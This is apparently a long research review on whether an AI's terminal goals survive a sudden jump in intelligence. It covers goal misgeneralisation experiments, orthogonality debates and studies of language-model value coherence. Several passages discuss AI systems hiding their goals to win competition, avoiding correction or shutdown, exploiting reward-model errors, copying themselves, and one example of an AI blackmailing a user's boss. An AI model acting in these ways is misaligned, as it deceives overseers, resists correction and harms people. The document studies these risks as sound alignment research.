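Byrnes agrees that evolution is a poor comparison, so he invents a designer, Ev, who creates people 100,000 years ago and wants them to spread their genes. She gives them a powerful ability to learn, along with drives such as a dislike of pain and a taste for sugar, and checks that they behave sensibly in Africa. When she comes back today, she finds contraceptives, video games and people taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. The drives are the same, but people have created options she never considered.

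Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace have argued that humans still largely do what natural selection favored, since they have children and might one day spread through the universe. Byrnes replies by imagining evolution as a designer named Ev. Whether she would be pleased with the result depends on exactly what she wanted, he argues, but she would be surprised either way. Developers could be just as surprised by what their AIs do, even if they had designed the AIs' basic drives with care.

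### The case that alignment generalises further

Beren Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, argues that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about. A mathematician can usually check a proof more easily than find one, and small children know what they want long before they are good at getting it. Developers find that a reward model, which scores another model's outputs during training, can be much smaller than the model it scores. An AI that is unsure whether an outcome is good can assume it is bad, but one that is unsure how to achieve an outcome has to explore.

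Language models also learn a lot about human values from text, and Millidge thinks their moral judgements are not obviously worse than people's. He contrasts this with the difficulty AI agents had with long tasks. His evidence about agents is now out of date, since Anthropic says its models do a lot of AI research with only high-level supervision.

Millidge makes a good case that a capable AI will understand what people value. But it also has to act on that understanding, and he admits that he doesn't fully know how to instil values in the parts of a system that act without explicit planning. Soares thinks correct answers to moral questions are little evidence either way. He says that chimpanzees follow human cues better than squirrels do, but that this doesn't make an enhanced chimpanzee more likely to give up its hunger for the sake of its genes.

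A more capable system is also more likely to find errors in the reward model that judges its plans. Suppose the reward model wrongly gives its highest score to one plan in 10,000. A system that considers ten plans has about a 0.1% chance of finding such a plan, while one that considers a million will find about a hundred and may well choose one. Millidge acknowledges this danger if developers let a system optimise directly against its reward model without restraint.

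Byrnes thinks the two sides are partly imagining different systems. Human preferences can cover things nobody yet knows how to do. Byrnes doesn't know how to make a terrible plague, for example, but he opposes making one. So an AI reliably motivated to follow human preferences could apply them well beyond its current abilities. The pessimists doubt that this motivation would survive everything the AI later discovered.

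Whether learned goals carry over depends largely on who makes the discoveries. Byrnes divides intellectual progress into coming up with ideas, selecting the good ones and building on them. If people help with the selecting, they learn about new options and can say which ones they want. If an AI does all three by itself, it keeps changing its own concepts and options, and the feedback it got from people covers less and less of what it can do.

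Byrnes leans towards pessimism because he expects developers to build the more independent kind of AI. He wrote in early 2025 that publicly available models didn't yet do all three to any significant degree, which may no longer be true. One commenter replied that language models learned from a much more detailed account of human values than Ev's simple drives, and expected each generation to be only a little more capable than the last, which would give developers time to correct mistakes. Byrnes answered that making models bigger is different from letting them learn on their own, as people did when they went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with basically the same brains they had 100,000 years ago.

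### Skilled agents with the wrong goal

Trained systems have already kept their skills while pursuing the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation, though the classic examples come from simple games. The best-known example uses CoinRun, which *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how agents cope with new levels. A character starts at the far left and has to reach a coin at the far right without hitting obstacles, which kill it.

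In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues gave agents 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. They trained the agents with the coin at the end of every level, then moved it to random places the agents could reach. The agents could still get through the levels, but they often missed the coin and went on to the end.

The reward was correct throughout. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses this example to distinguish goal misgeneralisation from goal misspecification, in which developers train a system on the wrong objective. The two can occur together.

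A success rate can hide an agent's failure to learn the intended goal. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps and then moved the coin. The agent still got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. *CoinRun* suggests that the trained agent may have done better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. It didn't seek out the coin, and it kept moving to the right after passing it.

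Langosco and colleagues found the same pattern with a mouse in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they put it elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes another of their experiments, in which agents used keys to open chests. The agents trained with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agents still collected all the keys. They seemed to have learned to value keys for their own sake.

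In CoinRun, more varied training levels were enough to prevent the mistake. Langosco and colleagues found that agents missed the coin less often when more of their training levels put it in a random place. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues trained an agent with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level, and it learned to go for coins anywhere in the level. But developers have to know which feature to vary, which is much harder when they can't foresee the situations a more capable system will face.

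The 2023 researchers tried to avoid this requirement with an algorithm called ACE. Their agent kept learning in levels where the coin had moved, without any reward information from them, and they report that it learned the correct goal. But it still needed experience of the new levels, and a system that jumped straight into dangerous situations might get that experience too late.

These tests changed an agent's surroundings but did not make it more capable. The goal it had learned seems to have carried over intact, since an agent that had learned to run to the end still ran to the end. The experiments therefore show that training can instil an unintended goal without anyone noticing, but not that goals change. They are relevant to a jump in intelligence because a more capable system can reach situations that its training never included.

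More skill can also make the results of a wrong goal worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* points out that improving the part of a planner that predicts outcomes helps it pursue the wrong goal if the part that scores them is biased. Suppose the mouse's maze has 100 squares, with the cheese equally likely to be on any of them. A clumsy mouse that wanders through 60 squares before reaching the corner finds the cheese 60% of the time, while a skilled mouse that gets there in 20 squares finds it only 20% of the time.

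### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a formal definition of goal misgeneralisation, which requires an agent to be capable both in training and in new situations but to pursue the wrong goal in the new ones. This excludes agents that fail only because they lack the skill. The paper uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for cases like Carlsmith's gold coins, where two goals produce the same behaviour in training.

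*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reviews cases in which further training on a single subject, such as harmful advice, made a language model misaligned in many other areas, an effect called emergent misalignment. Unlike the CoinRun tests, these cases involve a change in the model itself, but a change in behaviour doesn't establish that the model had a terminal goal before or after the training.

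Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, in *Selective Generalization* (2025), tested seven ways to prevent such side effects using limited alignment data. Adding that data to the training mix was not enough. The best method was a simple penalty that kept the model's answers on the alignment examples close to its original ones. With all seven methods, preserving more of the model's alignment meant giving up some of the new capability.

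This is close to a test Pope had called for, which would combine an alignment method with an advance in capabilities and measure whether the two interfere with each other. The result counts somewhat against the hope that alignment will carry over without extra effort, though it is mildly encouraging that a simple method helped. But the experiment added capabilities through ordinary further training, which is very different from a jump to superintelligence.

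Researchers know less about systems that work on long tasks. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) warns that feedback can reward an agent for seeming correct, and that a small error in its objective can affect many later actions before anyone notices. Some developers use process reward models, which score each step of an agent's reasoning instead of only the final answer. Most of the evidence that these models work comes from mathematics, where steps can be checked individually. That evidence doesn't show that the models can detect an agent taking sensible steps towards the wrong objective.

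### Which arguments need a sudden jump?

Most of the reasons to expect wrong goals don't require a sudden jump in capabilities. The CoinRun agents pursued the wrong goal without becoming more capable. Even a system that improves slowly gets more evidence about its beliefs than about its goals, and one component can take over a network through many small updates. The Goodfire post states that its argument doesn't need recursive self-improvement, and Byrnes expects the transition to independent learning to be more gradual than a single training run, perhaps taking a couple of years.

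A sudden jump matters mainly because it could end people's chance to correct mistakes in a system's goals. Suppose each round of training removes a fifth of the remaining mismatch between those goals and the ones its developers want. After ten rounds, about 11% of the mismatch is left. If the system becomes too capable to correct after three rounds, 51% remains. The system can keep correcting its mistaken beliefs without human help, so it may become much better at pursuing goals that were only partly corrected. This example assumes that developers can recognise the mismatch; if they couldn't, extra rounds wouldn't help.

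The claim that people won't be able to step in therefore depends most on suddenness, though people could also fail to step in because they weren't paying attention. Alignment methods could stop working even if progress is gradual, but developers would have a better chance to replace each method as it failed. Millidge's hopes also look more reasonable in that case, because people can correct an AI's judgement as new options appear.

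If a trained system starts with only loose tendencies, the timing of the jump also matters. Developers can test a definite goal that forms before the jump, and the system can try to protect it. If the goal forms during the jump, the system has no settled goal to preserve until then, and by the time it has one, its developers may no longer be able to change it.

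## Would greater intelligence push an agent toward particular goals?

Greater intelligence might push some agents toward particular goals, but nobody has shown that it would do so for every agent, regardless of its initial goals. If training overwrites a goal, or an agent mistranslates it into a new model of the world, the goal could turn into almost anything. Some philosophers and AI researchers instead expect more intelligent agents to come to care about morality, intelligence for its own sake, or whatever the humans who wrote their training data cared about.

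Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, pictures an agent's changing terminal goal as a path through the space of all possible goals and asks where such paths can end. He credits the idea to Stuart Armstrong. If intelligence never pushes goals in any direction, a path can end at almost any goal. If a single true morality moves every mind intelligent enough to grasp it, all paths end in the same place. If there are only a few endpoints, designers would have to start an AI close enough to a good one. Häggström links the first case to the orthogonality thesis, but it describes goal persistence instead.

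### Moral truths that motivate

An old hope about intelligent machines is that they would work out what is right and then do it. This would happen if three claims were true:

1. There are objective moral truths, which hold whatever anyone happens to want.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent would find out what they are.
3. Any such agent that found out would act on them.

Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and notes that philosophers dispute every part of it. Someone can also believe in moral truths and doubt the rest. One defender of the argument is about 85% confident that moral truths exist but only about 50% confident that the orthogonality thesis is false. Those figures are consistent only if, given that moral truths exist, the chance that a superintelligence would both find them and act on them is about 59%.

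Defenders of the claim about discovery compare morality with mathematics. Nobody learns by observation that there are infinitely many prime numbers, yet a superintelligence would surely know it. If intelligence can reach truths like that, perhaps it can reach moral truths too. Some moral realists reject the comparison. They argue that a false claim in mathematics leads to a contradiction, but a mind could want nothing except paperclips and never contradict itself. On their view, beliefs form many separate clusters, each perfectly consistent. Reasoning leads a mind to a cluster near the beliefs it started with, and nothing marks the true cluster as true. A mind that started far from the true cluster might never reach it, however well it reasoned.

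This reply isn't decisive, because people sometimes seem to realise that something isn't worth pursuing without finding any contradiction in it. But nobody has explained how an AI would get that ability, or why better planning would produce it.

Defenders of the view that moral knowledge would motivate an agent cite Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. They think that if he became fully rational, he would see that the day of the week doesn't affect how bad a pain is, and he would start to care about pain on Tuesdays. They argue that an agent whose goal is to make paperclips would likewise see that happiness is worth more than paperclips. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson finds it strange that an AI could master moral philosophy well enough to deceive people and never use it to question its own goal. He accepts that this is possible but denies that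 it is trivial. Critics point to intelligent psychopaths, who understand morality and ignore it. Defenders answer that even psychopaths care about their own suffering, and that it takes a difficult argument to see why other people's suffering should count equally.

Hume's view of motivation would defeat the claim at once, but *Superintelligence 9*, a discussion of Bostrom's book, calls Bostrom wise not to rely on it. Besides an overriding desire, he describes three other ways in which the orthogonality thesis could survive even if moral beliefs can motivate:

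- An agent could become extremely intelligent without ever forming the beliefs that motivate.
- A mind could be so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire.
- An agent could be superb at choosing means and lack some other faculty that it would need to grasp moral facts.

These possibilities protect the thesis as a claim about which agents could exist, but they don't show which kind developers will build. The training that makes a system good at science may also give it the faculty it needs for morality. Defenders of moral insight expect this because an AI able to outwit humanity would have to reason well about many unfamiliar subjects, and they see no reason why morality would be an exception. They say that we can easily imagine a brilliant scientist who rejects evolution, but that doesn't make one likely. The comparison is weakened by the fact that rejecting evolution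 would lead a scientist to make bad predictions, whereas an AI could reject morality and still predict accurately.

The outcome might also be bad for people even if all three claims are true. As Häggström points out, Bostrom considers the possibility that the true morality is to maximise pleasure. A superintelligence would then have a strong moral reason to turn all matter, including human brains, into the arrangement that produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom proposes leaving the Milky Way to people and animals and converting the other galaxies, but an AI that followed this morality strictly would convert the Milky Way as well.

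A sudden jump helps the argument if moral insight requires intelligence far above the human level. A slowly improving AI would then spend a long time dangerous but not yet good, and a jump might skip most of that period. The AI would still have to gain the insight before it did anything irreversible. It might also resist being converted. A paperclip agent that expected moral philosophy to end its interest in paperclips would be in the same position as Gandhi with the pill, so it would have a reason to avoid the subject or to build a successor that couldn't think about it. A jump would leave it less time to take such precautions.

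### Questioning a goal

Another argument starts from the ability to think about one's own goals rather than from moral truths. People seem to have this ability, and it may be part of what "intelligence" ordinarily means. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for worrying about superintelligence depends on using "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a superintelligent AI could escape human control concerns general intelligence, a greater amount of what humans have. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a goal that somebody else has supplied. Müller and Cannon accept both claims, each in its own sense, but the claims are then about different kinds of agent, so no conclusion about danger follows from combining them.

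Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with an army. A foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order. A general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and may decide to lose the battle to win the war. A Go program such as AlphaZero is like the soldier, since it beats everyone but has no knowledge of the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to consider more than the game and realise, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon see no principled reason why an AI that can realise this could not also think that some things matter more than winning at Go.

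Häggström replies that the AI could have both thoughts, because a superintelligence can by definition think about anything that people can, but that does not mean it would agree with them. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe that the moon is green cheese, because that claim is false. An agent that cares only about winning at Go would also consider it false that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. To this agent, "negative utility" means fewer wins, and "other things being equal" means that the killing does not reduce the number of wins. The claim is therefore false by the agent's own standard, and a very intelligent agent would be good at rejecting it. Someone who means that killing is bad by an objective standard is returning to the argument about moral truths.

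Häggström argues that an agent wondering whether to give up paperclips to protect ecosystems would still judge both goals by its present one. He considers it an open question how often a superintelligence would examine its terminal goal at all. He expects it to change that goal only in special cases, such as when a stronger AI that can read its code threatens it.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't rise above its narrow view. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had never been simply to maximise paperclips, but must have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier aim. He concedes that this answer is slightly circular, because it assumes that an agent can have such a simple, stable goal, which anyone who believes that moral truths motivate every intelligent mind would deny.

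Häggström's argument is stronger when an agent has a definite goal. Müller and Cannon's own example of the general supports him, because she gives up a battle to win the war and nothing in her wider view makes her stop wanting to win it. An agent can step back from one task after another and judge each by the same final aim. Müller and Cannon point out that humans do revise their goals and act on the new ones. Häggström attributes this to confusion about what they ultimately want, which leads people to try out different aims and lets others influence them easily. A superintelligent paperclip maximiser would not be confused about its goal, and the nearest human equivalent he can think of is a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for heroin.

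But a trained network's goals may be as unclear as people's are. If the network has only a loose set of tendencies, it has no settled criterion for judging a new goal, and Häggström's reply doesn't apply. Reflection could then change those tendencies a great deal, and Müller and Cannon may be right that a general intelligence would revise its goals, though they haven't shown what it would revise them to.

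A jump in intelligence would probably let an agent reflect far more. Suppose each round of reflection moves the agent's goals 1% of the remaining distance towards some endpoint. Ten rounds would move them about 10% of the way, and 500 rounds more than 99%. A person might not get through 500 rounds in a lifetime, but a much faster mind might finish them in an afternoon. Extra rounds would make no difference, though, if each round left the goals where they were, as it would for Häggström's paperclip maximiser. And if the direction varied from one round to the next, more reflection could take the goals somewhere nobody would have predicted.

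### Making a complicated goal coherent

The philosopher Steve Petersen argues in *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016) that an AI with a complicated goal would have to work out what the goal means, and that doing so would bring it close to ethics. He starts with the instruction to maximise paperclips, which doesn't specify whether staples count, or clips too small to hold any paper, or clips in a computer simulation. Nor does it specify whether something still counts as a paperclip once all the paper and all the people have become paperclips too. Programmers couldn't answer every such question in advance, so the AI would have to learn the rest of its goal.

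An agent can learn something only if it has a standard that tells it when it has gone wrong, so it is hard to see at first how an AI could learn its terminal goal. If it has a standard for correcting that goal, then meeting the standard looks like its real terminal goal, and if it has none, any change is arbitrary. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma. He proposes coherence as the standard, which he thinks is substantial enough to guide the AI's reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself. For example, an AI that finds its goal both demands and forbids clips shorter than 20 nanometres has to resolve the conflict, and it can draw on all its other beliefs and desires to do so.

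Coherence also has to hold over time, so a coherent agent would have to treat its later selves as partners in the same plan. Petersen illustrates this with the philosopher Sharon Street's version of the man who ignores future Tuesdays. Hortense, who doesn't care what happens to her on future Tuesdays, books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little money on the anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen thinks she is less like one agent with odd tastes than like two agents at war.

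The argument extends to other people because software can copy itself. An AI planning for the future would see no sharp difference between a later version of itself and a separate descendant with the same goal. Bostrom similarly suggests identifying such agents by the goals that continue across versions and copies. Petersen adds that the AI is also connected to the designers who gave it its goal. It should fill the gaps in that goal by asking why they wanted paperclips, and it would conclude that they wanted useful ones. The designers' goals are in turn connected with other people's, and the AI has to reconcile the conflicts between them. Petersen thinks ethics may simply be this kind of impartial reasoning about everyone's goals.

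The backward step is the weakest. An agent has a reason to make its successors share its goal, because they can act on it, but this gives it no reason to adopt the goals of its predecessors, who have already done whatever they could to shape the agent. A mind whose paperclip goal conflicts with its designers' wish to stay alive could also become coherent by dropping either one. Petersen himself mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who tries to maximise suffering.

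The argument is stronger for an AI whose goal is still incomplete and which treats human intentions as evidence about how to complete it. Such an AI would consult its designers because it already cares about pursuing the goal they meant. Developers might be able to train an AI to care about this, but intelligence alone wouldn't make it care.

Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30%. His summary of the argument contains six claims, counting the one about predecessors. If they were independent and equally likely, each would need to be about 82% likely to give that figure. He also allows for a large exception, in which a superintelligence is given the simple goal of making as many paperclips as possible, with a paperclip specified exactly by its alloy, shape and size. It would have nothing to learn about its goal, and people would be in serious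 trouble.

A jump in intelligence would make the AI better at finding and resolving conflicts between its aims. But its designers would have less time to tell it what they had meant, and it might settle the remaining questions about its goal by itself. It could also settle them while still fairly weak and then protect the answers, as an agent with a definite goal has reason to do. Petersen's hope therefore depends on the AI becoming very intelligent before its goal is settled.

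### Goals that win in competition

Even if no agent changes its goals, some goals could become more common than others, because agents with those goals may gain more resources and produce more successors. The strongest version of this idea follows the philosopher Nick Land, who thinks that means tend to become ends. Intelligence improves every other means, so on this view intelligence is the goal that prevails in the long run. Defenders of this view grant that a paperclip maximiser is possible, and they don't expect the agents that prevail to be kind to people. They claim only that among agents that compete and improve themselves, those that want more intelligence will outdo those with narrow goals.

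An agent that values paperclips would be at a disadvantage against one that values intelligence. Whenever its model of the world changes, it has to work out what counts as a paperclip in the new model. It also has to make sure that each successor still cares about paperclips. The agent that values intelligence can skip some of this work and put the effort into growth.

The standard reply is that a paperclip agent can do everything its rivals do. It can study physics, gather computing power and improve its own design for as long as competition lasts, and make paperclips later. If it wants paperclips badly enough, it would hide that goal whenever revealing it meant losing. So there is no reason a narrow goal should make an agent less competitive, provided the agent is patient and plans far enough ahead.

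This reply works only if the paperclip agent can easily pass on its goal, and nobody knows how to do that for a far more capable successor. An agent that is happy for any successor to have power can check its successors far less. It can try reckless new designs and send copies of itself everywhere without worrying that they will turn to other aims. Countries have gained a great deal of influence by founding colonies that later broke away, and an agent that cared only about influence might not mind if its successors did the same.

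A small difference in growth rates can matter if competition lasts long enough. Suppose that 1% of the AI systems in an economy seek influence for its own sake, and that these systems grow by 10% in each generation. The other 99% seek to make paperclips and grow by 9%, because they use a small share of their resources to check their successors. The influence-seekers catch up after about 500 generations. If checking cuts the other group's growth to 5%, they catch up after about 100.

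Selection also favours some stability, because an agent that doesn't care at all what its successors want will soon have few successors like itself. Competition would therefore tend to produce an intermediate level of loyalty to a goal, with less loyalty where unclaimed resources are plentiful and speed matters more. This makes it hard to predict a single winner. "More intelligence" may also not be one goal. A mind could explore endless kinds of mathematics, and two agents that both wanted to be more intelligent could do very different things with the universe.

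The selection argument doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis, even in its strong form. Critics point out that the strong form is about what a skilled designer could build from scratch, which is compatible with competition favouring some of those designs over others. Competition also wouldn't necessarily change any particular agent's goal. An agent whose goal is to make paperclips could lose every contest and keep that goal, just as a species can die out without any animal in it turning into another species. Selection can alter one agent's goal only by acting on its parts, such as components that may compete for influence during training, or on the sequence of successors it builds.

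A sudden jump weakens the selection argument more than it weakens the others. Selection needs many rounds of competition between agents that differ, and a single system that leaps ahead of everyone may have no rivals. It could prevent rivals from arising and then spend its resources on paperclips indefinitely. Defenders of the argument answer that staying in control would be difficult, since the system would have to repair itself, control its descendants and anticipate threats that it can't fully model. They are probably right that it would be difficult, but this gives the system an instrumental reason to be intelligent without changing its terminal goal. Competition could continue between the system's parts, but a system able to inspect them might suppress it, perhaps becoming less adaptable as a result.

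A slow rise with many competing systems would give selection much more time to favour goals that nobody chose.

### Values learned along with knowledge

Language models learn both their knowledge and their values from human writing. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to them. He bases this on how these models learn and on the claim that any real intelligence needs values in order to think at all.

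The second part rests on the frame problem, which is that no agent can examine everything that might matter to a decision. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a chess game could follow around 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> courses. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10<sup>2000</sup> forms. No computer could evaluate them all. Heylighen argues that people and animals cope because their values direct their attention to what is relevant. An agent that judged every possible step only by its effect on paperclips would have too many possibilities to evaluate. It could never even finish listing the obstacles to paperclip production, which range from termites to meteorites.

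A language model avoids this by generating continuations that are plausible given the text it has learned from. If someone asks it to complete a sentence about killing innocent people, it will almost certainly write that this is wrong, because that is what people write. If someone asked it to design a system for maximising paperclips, it would discuss machinery and materials. Heylighen sees no chance that it would suggest human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in ordinary human reasoning leads to that idea.

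An intelligent system does need some way to ignore most possibilities, but the filter doesn't have to be an ethical one. A burglar and a doctor who enter the same house will notice different things, and the burglar's attention to locks and cameras is no less useful because his purpose is bad. Chess programs don't examine every possible game, and they became better than any human with filters that concern only chess. So the frame problem shows that a paperclip agent would need a good sense of what matters for paperclips, but not that it would need to care about people.

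Human writing also contains much more than its authors' approval and disapproval. A model that can continue a sermon can also continue a crime novel, and doing both well requires it to represent how honest people and murderers think. Developers then train the model further to produce helpful answers, and Heylighen accepts that this training matters. He describes an AI that tries to save a user's job by finding material to blackmail the user's boss, and he recommends guardrails, meaning training that makes the model refuse such actions. This training would be unnecessary if plausible continuations were reliably ethical.

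His account is therefore mainly about how language models begin. It gives a good reason to doubt that a model trained on human text would start out with making paperclips as its only goal, which has some value because an AI's starting values could affect the ones it ends up with. But a system that learns two things together can later lose one and keep the other. A child may learn history and patriotism from the same teacher, then keep the history and give up the patriotism. Later training on different rewards could likewise change a model's goals while it continues to use what it learned from the text.

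Heylighen also argues that today's models are safe because they have no drive to survive. Living things had to maintain themselves or die, so evolution gave them goals of their own. Developers and users select AI systems for usefulness, and he thinks the systems take their goals from users' requests. This doesn't answer Bostrom, because a system asked to fetch coffee has an instrumental reason to stay switched on until it has done so. Heylighen replies that the system would consider only steps that seemed normal in context, so his argument again depends on whether the system's filter for relevance also rules out immoral steps.

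He also doubts that there will be an intelligence explosion. In his view, thinking harder gives diminishing returns because a mind can't learn much more about the world without collecting new data. If he is right, a sudden jump is less likely, but if one happened anyway, it would weaken his case for shared values. A system far beyond human ability would have learned much of what it knew from its own experiments and from other AIs, and that knowledge would depend less on human values. AlphaZero, for example, became superhuman at Go by playing against itself, without using human games.

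Selection could then work against people as well. Heylighen warns that if AI agents could copy themselves, and the copies varied, those best at spreading would become more common whether or not they were useful to anyone. They might compete with people for electricity. He therefore advises against giving AI agents the ability to copy themselves.

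## What do experiments on language models show?

Experiments show that a language model's measured values depend on how developers trained it, how the question is worded and whether the model reasons before answering. These experiments don't show whether a terminal goal would survive a sudden jump in intelligence. To test that directly, researchers would have to take a system with a known terminal goal, make it far more intelligent and then check its goal again. No experiment has included a jump to superintelligence, and nobody knows what terminal goals, if any, today's language models have.

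Researchers therefore study things that are easier to measure. Some ask models to choose between statements or answer survey questions. A model's answers might come from a terminal goal, or they might only resemble what people tend to write on the subject. Other researchers give a model a goal in its instructions and test whether it keeps pursuing that goal. The model may do so only because training taught it to follow instructions, so if it drops the goal, its terminal goals may not have changed.

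If a large model has different values from a small one, that doesn't mean any system's goal has changed, because developers train each new model and the old one doesn't upgrade itself. Experiments comparing weaker and stronger models can still test some of the assumptions behind the arguments about jumps, such as whether more capable models have more definite goals.

### Coherent preferences

Omohundro's argument for goal preservation applies only to an agent with fairly consistent preferences. Mazeika and colleagues claimed in *Utility Engineering* (2025) that language models have such preferences and that larger models have more consistent ones. They gave models forced choices between statements about the world and found that a utility function could represent the answers. The answers stayed stable when the researchers repeated the questions, and they were transitive, so a model that preferred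 A to B and B to C also preferred A to C.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, reply that it is easy to find a utility function that fits a fixed set of choices. They think a better test is whether a model's preferences carry over to new cases. They took 100 statements from the earlier study and prepared seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. For a statement about a recession, for example, the versions might run from a severe recession to a very mild one. They paired each version with each of 30 other statements, gave a model the choice 20 times per pair, and recorded how often it chose the version. Making a recession milder should never make a model choose it less often over the same alternative.

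Their main measure, strict monotonicity, is the share of these seven-version sequences in which the model never chose a better version less often than a worse one. The average was 59.5% across 16 configurations of ten models. They tested six of the models both with and without step-by-step reasoning:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
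| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

The middle-sized GPT-5.4 model scored higher than the full one in both columns. Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model, scored 60.0%, about the same as the full GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Reasoning raised the GPT-5.4 models' scores more than size did, but it lowered GLM-4.5's. Comparisons by size are hard to interpret because developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, which is called distillation. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation might itself make preferences more coherent.

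The test is severe in that a sequence passes only if all six of its steps go the right way. If each step independently had a 92% chance of doing so, only about 60% of sequences would pass. A single different choice out of 20 can be enough to cause a failure. The models could also identify the better version, picking it 97% of the time when shown two side by side.

The test is lenient in another way, because a sequence also passes if the model's choices never change. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its choices varied unusually little from version to version. With reasoning, only 58% of its sequences showed a statistically clear upward trend, the lowest share of any configuration. Some of its high score may come from comparisons so one-sided that improving the statement made no difference. Unchanging choices in those comparisons are consistent with coherent preferences, but they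 reveal little about whether the model's preferences carry over to new cases.

Coherence also varied by subject. With reasoning switched on, models averaged 89% on statements about life and species but only 39% on personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text, which would be larger on personal freedom. But the study used only four statements on life and species and three on personal freedom, so the difference could easily be due to the particular statements chosen.

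The models' preferences are usually broadly consistent but not precisely so, and larger models aren't reliably better in this respect. We therefore can't assume that a system would have one exact utility function before a jump in capability, and the tests give little reason to think that greater capability alone would produce one.

### Random mistakes or the wrong goal?

If a model has no settled goal, it should fail differently from a model that competently pursues the wrong one. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two kinds of failure by running the same task many times and splitting the error into two parts:

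$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Suppose an agent is meant to put $100 into a fund each month. If it always puts in $80, all its error is bias. If it alternates between $60 and $100, it still averages $80, so the squared bias is still 400, but the variance is now also 400 and makes up half the error. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

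The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. As models reasoned longer or took more actions, variance accounted for a larger share of their errors. This could be because harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were still more incoherent, even though they were about as accurate.

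The effect of size depended on task difficulty. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions the share of random error stayed level or rose with size, although this trend was noisy. In a simpler experiment, the researchers trained networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

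Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, people should worry less about a jump that produces a single-minded optimiser and more about one that produces a very powerful but erratic system. But random error can make up a larger share of total error even as it shrinks. If a model's total error drops from 100 to 20 and its random error, or variance, drops from 40 to 15, variance rises from 40% to 75% of the total, even though both random and systematic error have fallen.

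The tests also measure error against answers that the researchers chose. A model with a secret goal of gaining power could still answer a chemistry question as well as it could, and its mistakes would not reveal that goal. Hägele and colleagues believe that the training objectives for their tasks were broadly correct, and they expect bias to dominate in capable models when developers train for the wrong thing. Their result is therefore much less reassuring about goal misgeneralisation, where game-playing agents consistently pursued a goal that nobody had intended.

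Random error may also be easier to remove than a wrong goal. When the researchers averaged several attempts by o4-mini at the same question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, but the bias didn't change. They caution that averaging is often impractical in the real world, where an agent can't undo an action and try again. A far more intelligent system might find other ways to check its plans before acting, so the incoherence of today's models is only weak evidence that a superintelligence would be incoherent.

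### Do measured values change with capability?

They do change, but not in one direction on every test. The best evidence for a steady trend comes from Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*. The Moral Machine experiment had collected 40 million human decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Takemoto gave similar dilemmas to 75 configurations of language models with between 0.27 billion and 1,000 billion parameters. He measured how strongly nine factors, including age, species and the number of people at risk, affected each model's choices. He then calculated the distance $D$ between the model's profile and the average human profile. If $S$ is the size of the model, the relationship is roughly:

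$$D\propto S^{-0.10}$$

Making a model ten times larger cuts its distance from people by about 21%, so halving the distance would take about a thousand times as many parameters. Models that reasoned before answering were also closer to people, especially among smaller models.

Size accounts for only about half of the variation between models, and Takemoto had to use estimated sizes for the proprietary ones. A larger model might also match human answers because it has learned more about what people say, even if its goals give no more weight to pedestrians' lives. An answer close to the human average also isn't necessarily right.

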